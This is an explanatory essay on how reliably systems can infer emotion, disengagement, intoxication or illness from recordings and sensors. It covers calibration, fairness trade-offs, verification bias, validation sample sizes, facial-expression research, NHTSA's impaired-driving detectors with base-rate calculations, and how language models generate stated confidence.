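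Multicalibrated systems can still disagree about one person. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can know an individual probability, but show that people can contest one. If two models disagree substantially about many people, the models predict different averages for some large group of those people. Comparing both predictions with the group's real average shows that at least one model is wrong. Correcting that model and repeating the comparison fairly quickly produces two models that agree about almost everyone.

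Two models may agree and both be far from the truth. We can't tell from outcomes alone whether every day has a 50 percent chance of rain or God fixed the wet days in advance by tossing a coin. Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom the models still disagree. They suggest giving such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is better for Kasey, which is feasible because there are so few cases. The procedure requires a rival model and plenty of outcome data, and normally neither is available to a worker accused of drinking.

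### Equal meaning or equal error rates

Suppose that 10 percent of day-shift workers and 20 percent of night-shift workers are disengaged, and that a system flags 60 percent of the disengaged workers on each shift. Suppose also that, on each shift, half of the workers it flags are disengaged, so its alerts are equally reliable on both. Among 1,000 day workers, it flags 60 of the 100 who are disengaged and 60 of the 900 who are attentive, or 6.7 percent of the attentive workers. Among 1,000 night workers, it flags 120 of the 200 who are disengaged and 120 of the 800 who are attentive, or 15 percent of the attentive workers. An attentive night worker is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as an attentive day worker.

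Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this follows from arithmetic. If b is the base rate,

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Her subject was COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders answered that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Both were right, since the recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones.

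Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the property, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

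*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly reconciles calibration with equal error rates by applying calibration to the score and equal error rates to the yes-or-no decision. However, an alert then no longer has the same chance of being right in both groups. If the system above flagged 10 percent of attentive workers and 60 percent of disengaged workers on each shift, its alerts would be right 40 percent of the time on the day shift and 60 percent on the night shift.

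Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend calibration with the example of two cities, one where it rains on 8 days in 10 and one where it rains on 2. A forecaster who predicts an 80 percent chance of rain every day in the first city and 20 percent in the second is more pessimistic about the first city's sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The defense is weaker for workers, because an attentive night-shift worker was already attentive before the system produced its score, and someone could have found that out by asking.

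### Who knows what state the worker was in?

All these measures require knowing Y, the worker's true state. A breath test can detect intoxication, but only for a few hours. A doctor or a laboratory can sometimes confirm an illness days later, though many ill workers never see a doctor. If an employer counts only workers with a doctor's note as ill, a calibrated system will seem to overstate the probability of illness.

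Disengagement has no agreed test. The employer could ask the worker, but the worker has good reason to claim to have been listening. It could also ask colleagues to rate the recording, but their ratings would measure how engaged the worker looked, and raters disagree with one another. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) compared different people's ratings of the same moments in recorded conversations. Agreement averaged 0.41 across three dimensions of emotion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Whether such ratings capture the state itself is a question of construct validity.

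Even a perfect test would show only whether the state was present, so calibration can't be used to check the claim that the state caused the missed questions.

### Testing only the people who look drunk

Suppose a camera system at a factory gate gives each of 1,000 people a 20 percent probability of intoxication, and 200 of them are intoxicated, so the system is exactly right on average. A supervisor breath-tests only the 100 who look worst, and 50 test positive. The test records make the system seem to understate intoxication, because half of those tested were intoxicated, not 20 percent. The records leave out the 900 untested people, of whom 150, or 17 percent, were intoxicated.

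Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that doctors have recommended a prostate biopsy only to men with high readings on a blood test, so they know little about how many men with low readings have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies from major medical journals.

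Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model for 10,000 cases. When people with the condition were twice as likely as others to have a recorded result, the model seemed to understate risk. When the chance of having a recorded result depended only on information the model already used, its calibration still looked correct. The supervisor at the gate relied on information the system did not use. The system gave all 1,000 people the same score, so whatever made 100 of them look worst had not affected that score.

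A vendor who retrained the system on the supervisor's tests would make things worse, because the system would learn to give such people 50 percent, and further tests chosen in the same way would seem to confirm that figure. Corbin and colleagues warn that a model fitted to selected cases can look well calibrated on them while overstating the risk for everyone else.

The supervisor can solve this problem by also testing 90 of the other 900 people, chosen by lottery. About 15 will be positive. Each of the 90 represents ten people, so the estimate for the 900 is 150 positives. Adding the 50 already found gives 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. Reweighting the original tests could not have produced this estimate, because the 900 had no chance of being tested.

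### A sound validation study

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to algorithms that search medical records. Clinicians check the record of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest, and the analysts weight each sampled patient by the number of patients that person represents. In the paper's example, an algorithm searched the records of 3,336 patients for breast cancer that had returned, and clinicians needed to read at most 175 records of patients it had not flagged.

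For a system that gives probabilities, the researchers should draw a random sample at each stated probability, including those too low to produce an alert. If intoxication occurs in 0.2 percent of worker-meetings, a random sample of 385 from all meetings would probably include at most one intoxicated worker. Someone who hasn't seen the system's output should then test each person, soon enough for the test to work. People who refuse a test can bring the bias back, so the study has to report how many refused and at which probabilities.

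The number of cases needed to check a stated probability p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Checking a claim of 20 percent to within 4 points takes 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0016, or about 385 cases. If the system has given 20 percent to only 1,000 people, and the question concerns just those people, 278 cases are enough. Rare states need a tighter margin, because 4 points either way is far too wide to be useful for a claim of 1 percent. Checking that claim to within half a point takes about 1,520 cases.

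The 385 cases should also come from 385 different people, since twenty meetings with one person who naturally speaks slowly add much less than meetings with twenty people. Even then, they are enough to check only one probability for one population. Checking five probabilities separately for four groups of workers, both in the office and on video calls, would take roughly 15,000 cases. An employer with 300 staff can't run such a study, and a vendor's results from another company's call center don't replace it, because the base rates and the microphones will be different.

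### When the system declines to answer

Abstention means that a system declines to name a cause because the evidence is too weak or because its operator has excluded the case. It helps only if the system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Giving everyone the base rate provides no basis for choosing which cases to leave out. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that in classifying patients' conditions, poor calibration on the rarer class made abstention unreliable. The same problem may affect rare causes of behavior such as illness and intoxication. Wen and colleagues found that abstaining when a language model reported low confidence improved results for one model and worsened them for another.

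Their main experiments use smaller models trained to forecast whether a speaker's emotion is about to change. At each point in a dialogue the system can commit to a prediction or wait. A method called conformal risk control sets the confidence it needs before it commits. The user chooses a limit α on the average loss, for example 0.1. A dialogue's loss is the share of the system's predictions that were wrong, and it is zero if the system made none. Using n dialogues with known answers, the method picks the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies

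(n × average loss + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the next dialogue. Because raising the threshold can remove correct predictions and so increase a dialogue's loss, the method uses the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This guarantees that the expected loss in a new dialogue is at most α, even if the model is poor, provided the new dialogue is exchangeable with the n dialogues. A system tuned on office meetings and moved to a call center would not meet that condition.

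The guarantee limits the average loss across all dialogues, and a dialogue in which the system gives no answer counts as zero loss. It does not limit the error rate among the dialogues the system answers. If a system gives no answer in 86 dialogues out of 100 and is wrong 57 percent of the time in the other 14, its average loss is 8 percent, which is within a limit of 10 percent.

Something very similar happened in the experiments. The average loss stayed within the limit in all twelve configurations, although some individual test runs exceeded it. On a dataset called MELD, one of the two models had an average loss of 8 to 14 percent, depending on the limit. In the dialogues where it made any prediction, its error rate was 51 to 57 percent, no better than a coin toss. It answered only 2 to 4 percent of the time, and these figures are rough because there were only 68 usable test dialogues.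 The other model's error rate on the same data was 15 to 31 percent where it answered.

A manager sees only the cases the assistant answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise an average loss below 10 percent even if most of those answers named the wrong cause. The manager needs to know what share of cases the assistant answers and, for each cause, how often its answers are wrong. Wen and colleagues also set a threshold for alarms, the predictions that an emotion is about to change. This kept the average loss within the limit too, but with a 10 percent limit on the larger DailyDialog dataset, the share of real changes that one model detected fell from 66 percent to 6 percent.

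## How accurately can machines infer emotion, attention, intoxication and illness?

No test measures anger or boredom the way a breath test measures alcohol, so researchers compare a machine's inferences with people's reports of what they feel or with observers' judgments. Those reports and judgments can be mistaken, so a system can score well against them and still be wrong about what a person feels.

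### Does a scowl mean anger?

Most products that read emotions from faces assume that each basic emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The journal's editors deliberately chose authors who disagreed with one another. According to Scientific American's *Expression of Doubt*, the team spent two and a half years reading about 1,000 papers.

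Inferring anger from a scowl is the same kind of step as inferring illness from slurred speech. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring anger this way. Angry people must scowl often (reliability, also called sensitivity), and people who aren't angry must scowl rarely (specificity). Both findings must hold across studies, cultures and situations (generalizability), and independent evidence must show that the people were angry (validity). They count reliability or specificity of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

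The largest meta-analysis in the review pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with figures for single emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. Lisa Feldman Barrett puts the figure for anger at about 25 percent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35 percent, but includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. On either figure, a camera system that detects anger only from scowls will miss most instances of it.

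The review has no overall figure for specificity, because most studies didn't report how often people scowled when they weren't angry. Barrett says people also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera samples 1,000 moments from meetings and the person on screen is angry in 40 of them. If people scowl in 25 percent of those angry moments, that gives 10 scowls. If they also scowl in 5 percent of the other 960 moments, that adds 48 more, and only 17 percent of the scowls come from angry people.

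Smiles have the same problem. Psychologists have long regarded the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. People also interpret expressions differently across cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea take a wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the expression of fear, as a threat.

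Even professional actors don't follow the expected facial patterns when they portray emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) analyzed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity. The researchers relied on human experts to code the facial movements because they found that software systematically miscoded some of them.

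### What defenders of basic emotions reply

Paul Ekman, whose fieldwork in the 1960s popularized the idea of universal facial expressions, told Nature that his views had not changed. He points to studies of spontaneous expressions and their links to the brain and body. Jessica Tracy, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks critics give too much weight to a handful of counterexamples, and cites an analysis of nearly 100 studies in which most people recognized an angry face. Tracy, Disa Sauter and two colleagues also object that the review caricatures their position. Sauter knows of no emotion researcher who believes that six emotions match six facial expressions one to one. The four researchers want a richer list of emotions, and measurements of voice and body as well as the face.

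Part of the dispute is about how many viewers must choose the same emotion word for their agreement to be meaningful. If viewers choose among six words, guessing would give each word about 17 percent of the answers. Some researchers regard a word that more than 20 percent of viewers choose as a meaningful common response, while others think 20 percent is far too low. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a claim about one employee, because a sign can do better than chance in a large experiment and still be wrong about most of the people who show it.

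Tracy's studies show that observers agree on what an angry face looks like, not that people who make that face are angry. The same limit applies to *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, which found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives the defenders stronger support because it used people's own reports of what they felt. It analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported feeling, so faces carry more information than six categories can express. But the study also found "massive individual differences in experience", and a manager can't tell from a correlation across thousands of viewers how often the inference is right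 for one worker.

Researchers in both camps distrust the commercial software. Ekman asked several of the largest software companies for evidence that their methods work, and had received no reply by 2020. Aleix Martinez, a co-author of the review, concedes that the software might reveal the average reaction of a group, such as an audience watching an advertisement.

### Agreement with the raters

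Developers usually train an emotion classifier on images or recordings that human raters labeled, then test it on more labels of the same kind. Its "accuracy" is how often its labels agree with the raters'. Barrett and colleagues advise readers of such studies to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

A classifier can agree with human raters much more often than it is right about what people feel. Suppose raters judge whether people in video clips are angry, and are right about 70 percent of the clips. A classifier matches the raters on 90 percent of clips, and is equally likely to disagree with them whether they are right or wrong. It is right when it agrees with correct raters (63 percent of clips) or disagrees with mistaken ones (3 percent), for a total of 66 percent. A vendor could nonetheless advertise the system as 90 percent accurate.

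Real raters may do worse than 70 percent. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that participants in customer-service conversations reported for their own messages with the labels outside annotators gave those messages. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A rating task can also make raters look more consistent than they are by limiting their answers. If it offers only six emotion words, raters can't answer that the person is concentrating, in pain or trying to look friendly. When experimenters offered other options, people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". Leaving those options out inflates agreement on anger, just as leaving "none of these" out of the assistant's note inflated the probability of disengagement.

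Raters' prejudices can also bias the labels. Mattioli and Cabitza (2024), in *Not in My Face*, cite research in which people read anger into ambiguous expressions more readily when the face was Black. They also describe a test on photographs of professional basketball players, in which two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's, assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. A system trained on biased labels can score highly on a benchmark with the same bias.

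In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) separates uncertainty that shrinks as annotators are added from disagreement that remains however many there are. Inoshita argues that high confidence in a label is therefore no evidence that a system has recovered what one person's emotion meant, and concludes that the person should have the final say. That conclusion depends on a moral premise, which Inoshita states openly, that a system must not be treated as the authority on something it cannot recover.

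Self-reports also have weaknesses, because people can fail to notice an emotion or lack the words for it. Measurements from a wristband don't solve this problem, because Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that reliably identifies a particular emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

### Systems that watch and listen

Newer models combine the face with the voice, the words and the scene, as both camps in the dispute recommend. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) tested several on emotion tasks. On recognizing emotions, GPT-4.1 scored 78 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76, while the open models scored between 26 and 52. On pairing emotions with their causes, GPT-4.1 scored 28 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38. A manager who asks "why" wants the cause, which these models were much worse at identifying than the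 emotion itself.

Scores also fall when the signal is poor, as it often is on a video call. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on recordings with missing or degraded signals. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 47. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. Sound helped a lot. When the recordings hid facial detail, removing the audio too lowered Gemini's score on a related measure from 50 to 37, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 47 to 31. Most of the seven were small or fast versions, so larger models may do better, but companies that analyze thousands of hours of meetings have a financial reason to choose the small ones.

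### Is anyone paying attention?

Engagement is harder to test than emotion because researchers don't agree on what it is. *OPEN* (2025) describes a review of 31 engagement datasets, all of students learning online. They defined and labeled engagement inconsistently, and only a few used questionnaires or scales that psychologists had validated. A vendor who trains a meeting tool on such data is applying judgments about students watching lessons to adults at work, who may look away from the screen to take notes.

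DAiSEE, one of the best-known datasets, contains 9,068 ten-second video clips. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) explains that ten annotators voted on each clip, rating boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration on four levels. They had to infer the student's internal state from only ten seconds of video. *EduGage* (2026) instead interrupted people during video lessons to ask about their attention, and linked 699 of their answers to sensor data from just before each question. It notes that the large video datasets rely mainly on outside raters.

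Some researchers now use AI to identify doubtful labels. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) used a vision-language model to judge clips from two datasets, then divided the clips by whether its judgment matched the human label. This can help researchers find ambiguous clips. But if a second system is tested only on the clips that matched, a high score may only mean that both systems respond to the same outward signs as the raters. For example, the paper's checklist for judging engagement includes whether the student is using a phone, which a student could be doing out of boredom or to look up a word.

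In a small classroom study, errors in identifying students' actions led to errors in judging their engagement. *Context Matters* (2026) used one model to list each student's actions from video and a language model to judge, from that list and from what classmates were doing, whether the student was engaged. It tested the system on 113 two-minute segments of eight students in a class that was new to the system. The "disengaged" verdicts were right 81 percent of the time when people listed the actions, but only 56 percent of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, because the system then labeled 38 percent of the engaged segments disengaged. The paper's own action-recognition model did better than Gemini.

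Students were disengaged in 35 percent of those segments, whereas workers in the running example are disengaged in 10 percent of meetings. Out of 10,000 worker-meetings, a system with the Gemini version's error rates would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 in which the worker was disengaged and wrongly flag 3,420 of the other 9,000, so only 21 percent of its flags would be right. Even with people listing the actions, the figure would be 46 percent. In the European Union, the AI Act also restricts employers' use of emotion recognition at work, however accurate the system is.

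### Drunk drivers in a simulator

Researchers studying intoxication can give volunteers a known dose of alcohol and measure its effects. In *Assessing the Feasibility of Vehicle-Based Sensors to Detect Alcohol Impairment*, Lee, Fiorentino and colleagues (2010) had 108 moderate to heavy drinkers drive a simulated route home from a city bar on three visits. The drivers had a placebo on one visit and, on the other two, enough alcohol to reach 0.05 or 0.10 grams per deciliter of blood, on either side of the 0.08 legal limit. Alcohol made them weave more within their lane. Using about eight minutes of driving, three algorithms correctly classified drivers as above or below the limit 73 to 86 percent of the time. Differences between drivers and between roads strongly affected the results.

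A later program reused these recordings to build a detector that could work in real time. *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes three detectors, for alcohol, drowsiness and distraction. NHTSA first published the study in 2022 and reissued it in September 2026 without technical changes. In each detector, many decision trees vote on whether the driver is impaired, and a second stage smooths the votes over time, since a driver who was drunk two minutes ago is probably still drunk. The alcohol detector used five minutes of driving at a time. The researchers trained it on about three-quarters of the drivers and tested it on the rest.

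The first version was useless. Its AUC was 0.50, where AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen drunk case a higher score than a randomly chosen sober one, and 0.50 is the result of guessing. The researchers then adjusted each signal, such as steering or lane position, to the individual driver:

z = (s − μ) ÷ σ

Here s is the signal, μ is the driver's own average when unimpaired, and σ is how much the signal normally varies for that driver. With this adjustment, a driver who always weaves a little no longer looks drunk because of it.

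| Version of the alcohol detector | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.50 | 3% | 99% | 68% | 55% |
| Adjusted to each driver | 0.78 | 89% | 59% | 68% | 51% |
| Adjusted, with head position | 0.77 | 95% | 56% | 69% | 51% |

The useless version almost never reports drunkenness, but it is right about two-thirds of the time because only about a third of the driving was above the limit. The adjusted version has the same accuracy. It catches most drunk drivers but also flags 41 percent of the others, a group that includes drivers who had drunk enough to reach 0.05.

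In a real car, the adjustment depends on recordings of the driver while sober, which a rental car does not have. Brown and colleagues suggest that a car could build up this baseline as the person drives, leaving out periods when the detector reports impairment. But if someone is drunk on the first few drives, the car may treat drunk driving as normal for that person. A meeting assistant that tries to judge slurred speech against a worker's usual voice has the same problem.

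### Drunk, tired or distracted?

A detector meant to identify a cause has to distinguish it from other causes that look similar. Brown and colleagues therefore ran each detector on the recordings made for the other two detectors. Every driver in the drowsiness recordings was sober, so every alcohol alert was false. The decision trees alone had a specificity of 91 percent, but the smoothing stage reduced this to 11 percent, so the system classified sober drivers as drunk about nine times out of ten. The researchers think that further tuning of the smoothing stage might fix this.

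Their wording makes other results hard to interpret. They report a "sensitivity" of 1.0 on the same sober drivers for the version that also used head position, but sensitivity can't be calculated without drunk drivers. This version flagged none of the sober drivers if they meant specificity, or all of them if they meant the share of drivers flagged. Their discussion says that the alcohol detector carried over "very well" to the drowsiness data, which suggests specificity but is hard to reconcile with the 11 percent. They use "sensitivity" in the same confusing way for the drowsiness detector, which they say performed poorly on the other recordings. They also say that the similarity between drunk and drowsy driving remains a significant challenge.

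A detector's alerts can be mostly false despite high specificity if the condition it detects is rare. In the alcohol recordings, where drivers were rarely distracted, the version of the distraction detector that used head position had a specificity of 98 percent, but only 7 percent of its alerts were correct.

A car with three detectors also needs a rule for when more than one reports a problem. Brown and colleagues suggest that distraction warnings should probably come first, because a distracted driver may crash within seconds. This is sensible for preventing crashes, but the warning then gives the most urgent cause, which may not be the most probable. An insurer who later reads "distraction" in the car's log might take it to mean that the driver wasn't drowsy or drunk.

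### How many flagged drivers would be sober?

A 2021 US law requires NHTSA to set a standard for technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers without the driver having to do anything, and then prevents or limits driving. The agency missed the law's November 2024 deadline. Its February 2026 report to Congress puts US driving trips at about 227 billion a year and cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020.

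If each episode is one trip, about 1 trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. A detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9 percent would catch nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips. It would also flag 0.1 percent of the 226.9 billion trips with sober drivers, or about 227 million. About 64 percent of the trips it flagged would therefore have sober drivers.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Impaired trips flagged | Sober trips flagged | Share of flagged drivers who are sober |
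|---|---|---|---|
| 89% and 59% (the adjusted simulator detector) | 113 million | 93 billion | 99.9% |
| 99% and 99% | 126 million | 2.3 billion | 95% |
| 99.9% and 99.9% | 127 million | 227 million | 64% |
| 99.99% and 99.99% | 127 million | 23 million | 15% |

NHTSA writes that 99.9 percent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false alarms and missed drunk drivers. It doesn't explain how it got that range, and a simple calculation gives about 227 million false alarms alone. The range would fit an accuracy of 99.99 percent or better.

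The calculation is rough because the trip and episode figures come from different surveys and years, and an episode may include more than one trip. At 99.9 percent accuracy, if there were ten times as many impaired trips, the share of flagged drivers who were sober would fall from 64 to 15 percent, though the number of false alarms would hardly change. The false alarms would also be spread unevenly. A sober driver who makes three trips a day would get about one a year on average, but someone whose tremor or eye condition triggers the sensor might get one every morning.

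In two 2024 reports, NHTSA found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. In February 2026 the agency knew of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9 percent accuracy, and it judged the error rate around the legal limit unacceptably high. Most camera systems in cars check for drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness, though the agency had found one announcement of an effort to put alcohol-detecting cameras in production vehicles.

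The main alternative is to measure the alcohol itself. A partnership between NHTSA and the car industry is developing sensors that test the driver's breath or shine light into the skin of a finger. Some state governments have tried a version in their own vehicles, but it requires the driver to blow toward a sensor. The passive versions, which require no such action, are not ready for sale. A working alcohol sensor would not mistake tiredness for drunkenness, as a detector based on swerving can, but it would still need an extremely low false-alarm rate because the same small share of drivers are drunk.

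### Illness in a voice or a phone

Developers have tried or marketed emotion-recognition software for diagnosing conditions from dementia to depression, according to Scientific American. This is plausible because illness can change how people speak and move. Depression often slows speech and lengthens pauses, and Parkinson's disease can make a voice quieter and more monotonous. A smartphone can record typing speed, walking patterns, sleep and how often someone leaves home.

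These signs can have many causes. People also pause because they are tired, careful or speaking a second language, and someone may stay at home because of depression, a broken ankle or a new remote job. Studies that compare patients with an equal number of healthy volunteers make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose a voice test for Parkinson's has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. In a study where half the participants have the disease, 90 percent of its positive results are correct. Among 10,000 workers of whom 20 have the disease, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 998, so fewer than 2 percent of its positive results would be correct.

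Comparing people with their own past helps here, as it did in the driving simulator. A phone that has recorded someone's typing for a year can detect that the typing has slowed. It can't determine whether the cause is a neurological disease, a new keyboard or a sore thumb. The change might still be a good reason to suggest seeing a doctor, but it would give an employer much less reason to act.

The ground truth also covers a different period from the one a manager wants explained. Depression questionnaires commonly ask about the previous two weeks, and a diagnosis of Parkinson's applies for life. A worker with either condition has good meetings as well as bad ones. To attribute one bad meeting to the illness, someone would have to know how often that worker has similar meetings for other reasons.

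### Illnesses that look like drunkenness

A system that uses a camera or microphone to detect drunkenness may pick up the outward signs correctly but attribute them to the wrong cause. Low blood sugar can cause slurred speech, confusion, irritability and an unsteady walk, and people with diabetes who take insulin are especially at risk of it. A stroke can slur speech and weaken one side of the body within minutes. Concussion and the aftermath of an epileptic seizure can also look like drunkenness.

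In the running example, the worker's probability of intoxication was 7 percent, because 10 of the 134 meetings with the pattern involved an intoxicated worker. Suppose that 5 of the meetings in the "none of these" row involved low blood sugar, and the assistant could not tell those workers from the intoxicated ones. If it labeled all 15 "intoxicated", one in three would need sugar quickly rather than discipline. The simulator studies do not estimate how often this would happen, because they tested for alcohol, tiredness and distraction, not medical emergencies.

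A breath test would show that the 5 workers had not been drinking, but not what was wrong with them. A positive test does not rule out an emergency either, since a drunk person can have a stroke, and alcohol can itself lower blood sugar. Mistaking a stroke for drunkenness is especially dangerous, because treatment works best in the first hours and colleagues may leave someone they think is drunk to sleep it off.

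### Are people any better?

Police officers in the United States use a standardized field sobriety test, which includes walking heel to toe, standing on one leg and following a moving object with the eyes. Lee and colleagues gave this test to their volunteers and found that their algorithms detected drivers at or above the legal limit about as well as the test did. Volunteers' test scores overlapped considerably between alcohol levels. The algorithms therefore matched a human procedure that makes many mistakes, and they did so in a simulator, with drivers whose alcohol levels the researchers had chosen.

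Police officers also normally have a reason to stop a car, such as swerving, which raises the base rate well above 1 in 1,800 before the test begins. If 30 percent of the drivers an officer tests are over the limit, and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, about 63 percent of those who fail will be over the limit. If the same test were used on every trip in the country, only about 1 in 450 of those who failed would be. Arrest records can make officers look more accurate than they are because drivers whom nobody suspects never take a breath test, an example of the verification bias described earlier.

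People infer emotions from faces well mainly when the task makes it easy. When researchers asked Hadza people in Tanzania to describe photographs of posed faces in their own words, 44 percent of answers for smiling faces were "happiness" and 65 percent for scowling faces were "anger". But participants also used "anger" for frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces. In the study by Le Mau and colleagues, people who rated the actors' photographs inferred different emotions from a face depending on whether they also read the scenario behind it.

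A manager may not read a face any better than the software does, but can often find out more. A colleague who sees someone slur their words can ask what is wrong, check whether one arm is weak, or call an ambulance. The assistant in the running case writes its note after the meeting, when it is too late to do any of these things.

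## What do language models do when asked why someone acted as they did?

A manager whose meeting software offers no explanation can describe the meeting to a chatbot and ask why the worker slurred some words and missed two questions. The language model behind the chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Developers train models to predict the next token using an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further to produce answers that people rate highly.

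The explanation therefore draws on what people have written about similar situations and on what the manager typed. The model usually has no record of how this worker normally speaks, whether they stammer, or how often their connection fails.

Written text is also a poor guide to base rates. People rarely write about a colleague whose microphone cut out, and when a story mentions slurred speech, somebody is usually drunk or ill. A model could learn from such stories that slurring points to alcohol, although in the running example only 7 percent of the meetings with the pattern involved an intoxicated worker.

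### What a chatbot's "80 percent" is

If the manager asks how sure the chatbot is, the reply may include a figure such as 80 percent. The model generates that figure as it generates the rest of its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that a language model outputs a sequence of tokens that spells out a number, rather than the number itself, as a classifier does. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

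Researchers have two other ways to estimate a model's confidence. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the first method to the confidence figure itself. The model starts to write a confidence of "0.", and the researchers look at the probability P(d) of each digit d that could come next:

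confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Adding 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range, so a 7 counts as 75 percent. If the model assigns probabilities of 50 percent to 7, 30 percent to 8 and 20 percent to 9, its confidence is 82 percent, whichever digit it writes.

A model's repeated answers can agree closely even when the answer is probably wrong. In the running example, disengagement is the most probable state, at 37 percent. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly and always named the most probable state would answer "disengaged" all 20 times it was asked. The manager might take this as near certainty, but the answer would be wrong in 63 percent of such meetings.

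Studies disagree about which measure of a model's confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which written confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and one in which agreement beat written confidence. It shows that the ranking can depend on how the measures are compared, even when the answers are identical. Written confidence can be almost useless in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

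Training can make written confidence better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* averaged the written confidence of the answers that agreed. Extra training cut the expected calibration error of this average from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other questions. Even after training, the error on these other questions was slightly higher than the original error on the first group. Like temperature scaling, such training needs cases with known answers, which employers rarely have.

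### Do models assign responsibility as people do?

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about how responsible someone is for a bad outcome, or how much blame they deserve. Some scenarios adapt classic psychology experiments. In one, a general, a platoon leader and a soldier all take part in a strike on a building, and only the general doesn't know that workers are inside. Other scenarios retell posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Two psychology experts answered each question with "high", "medium", "low" or "no", and the researchers kept only the questions they agreed on.

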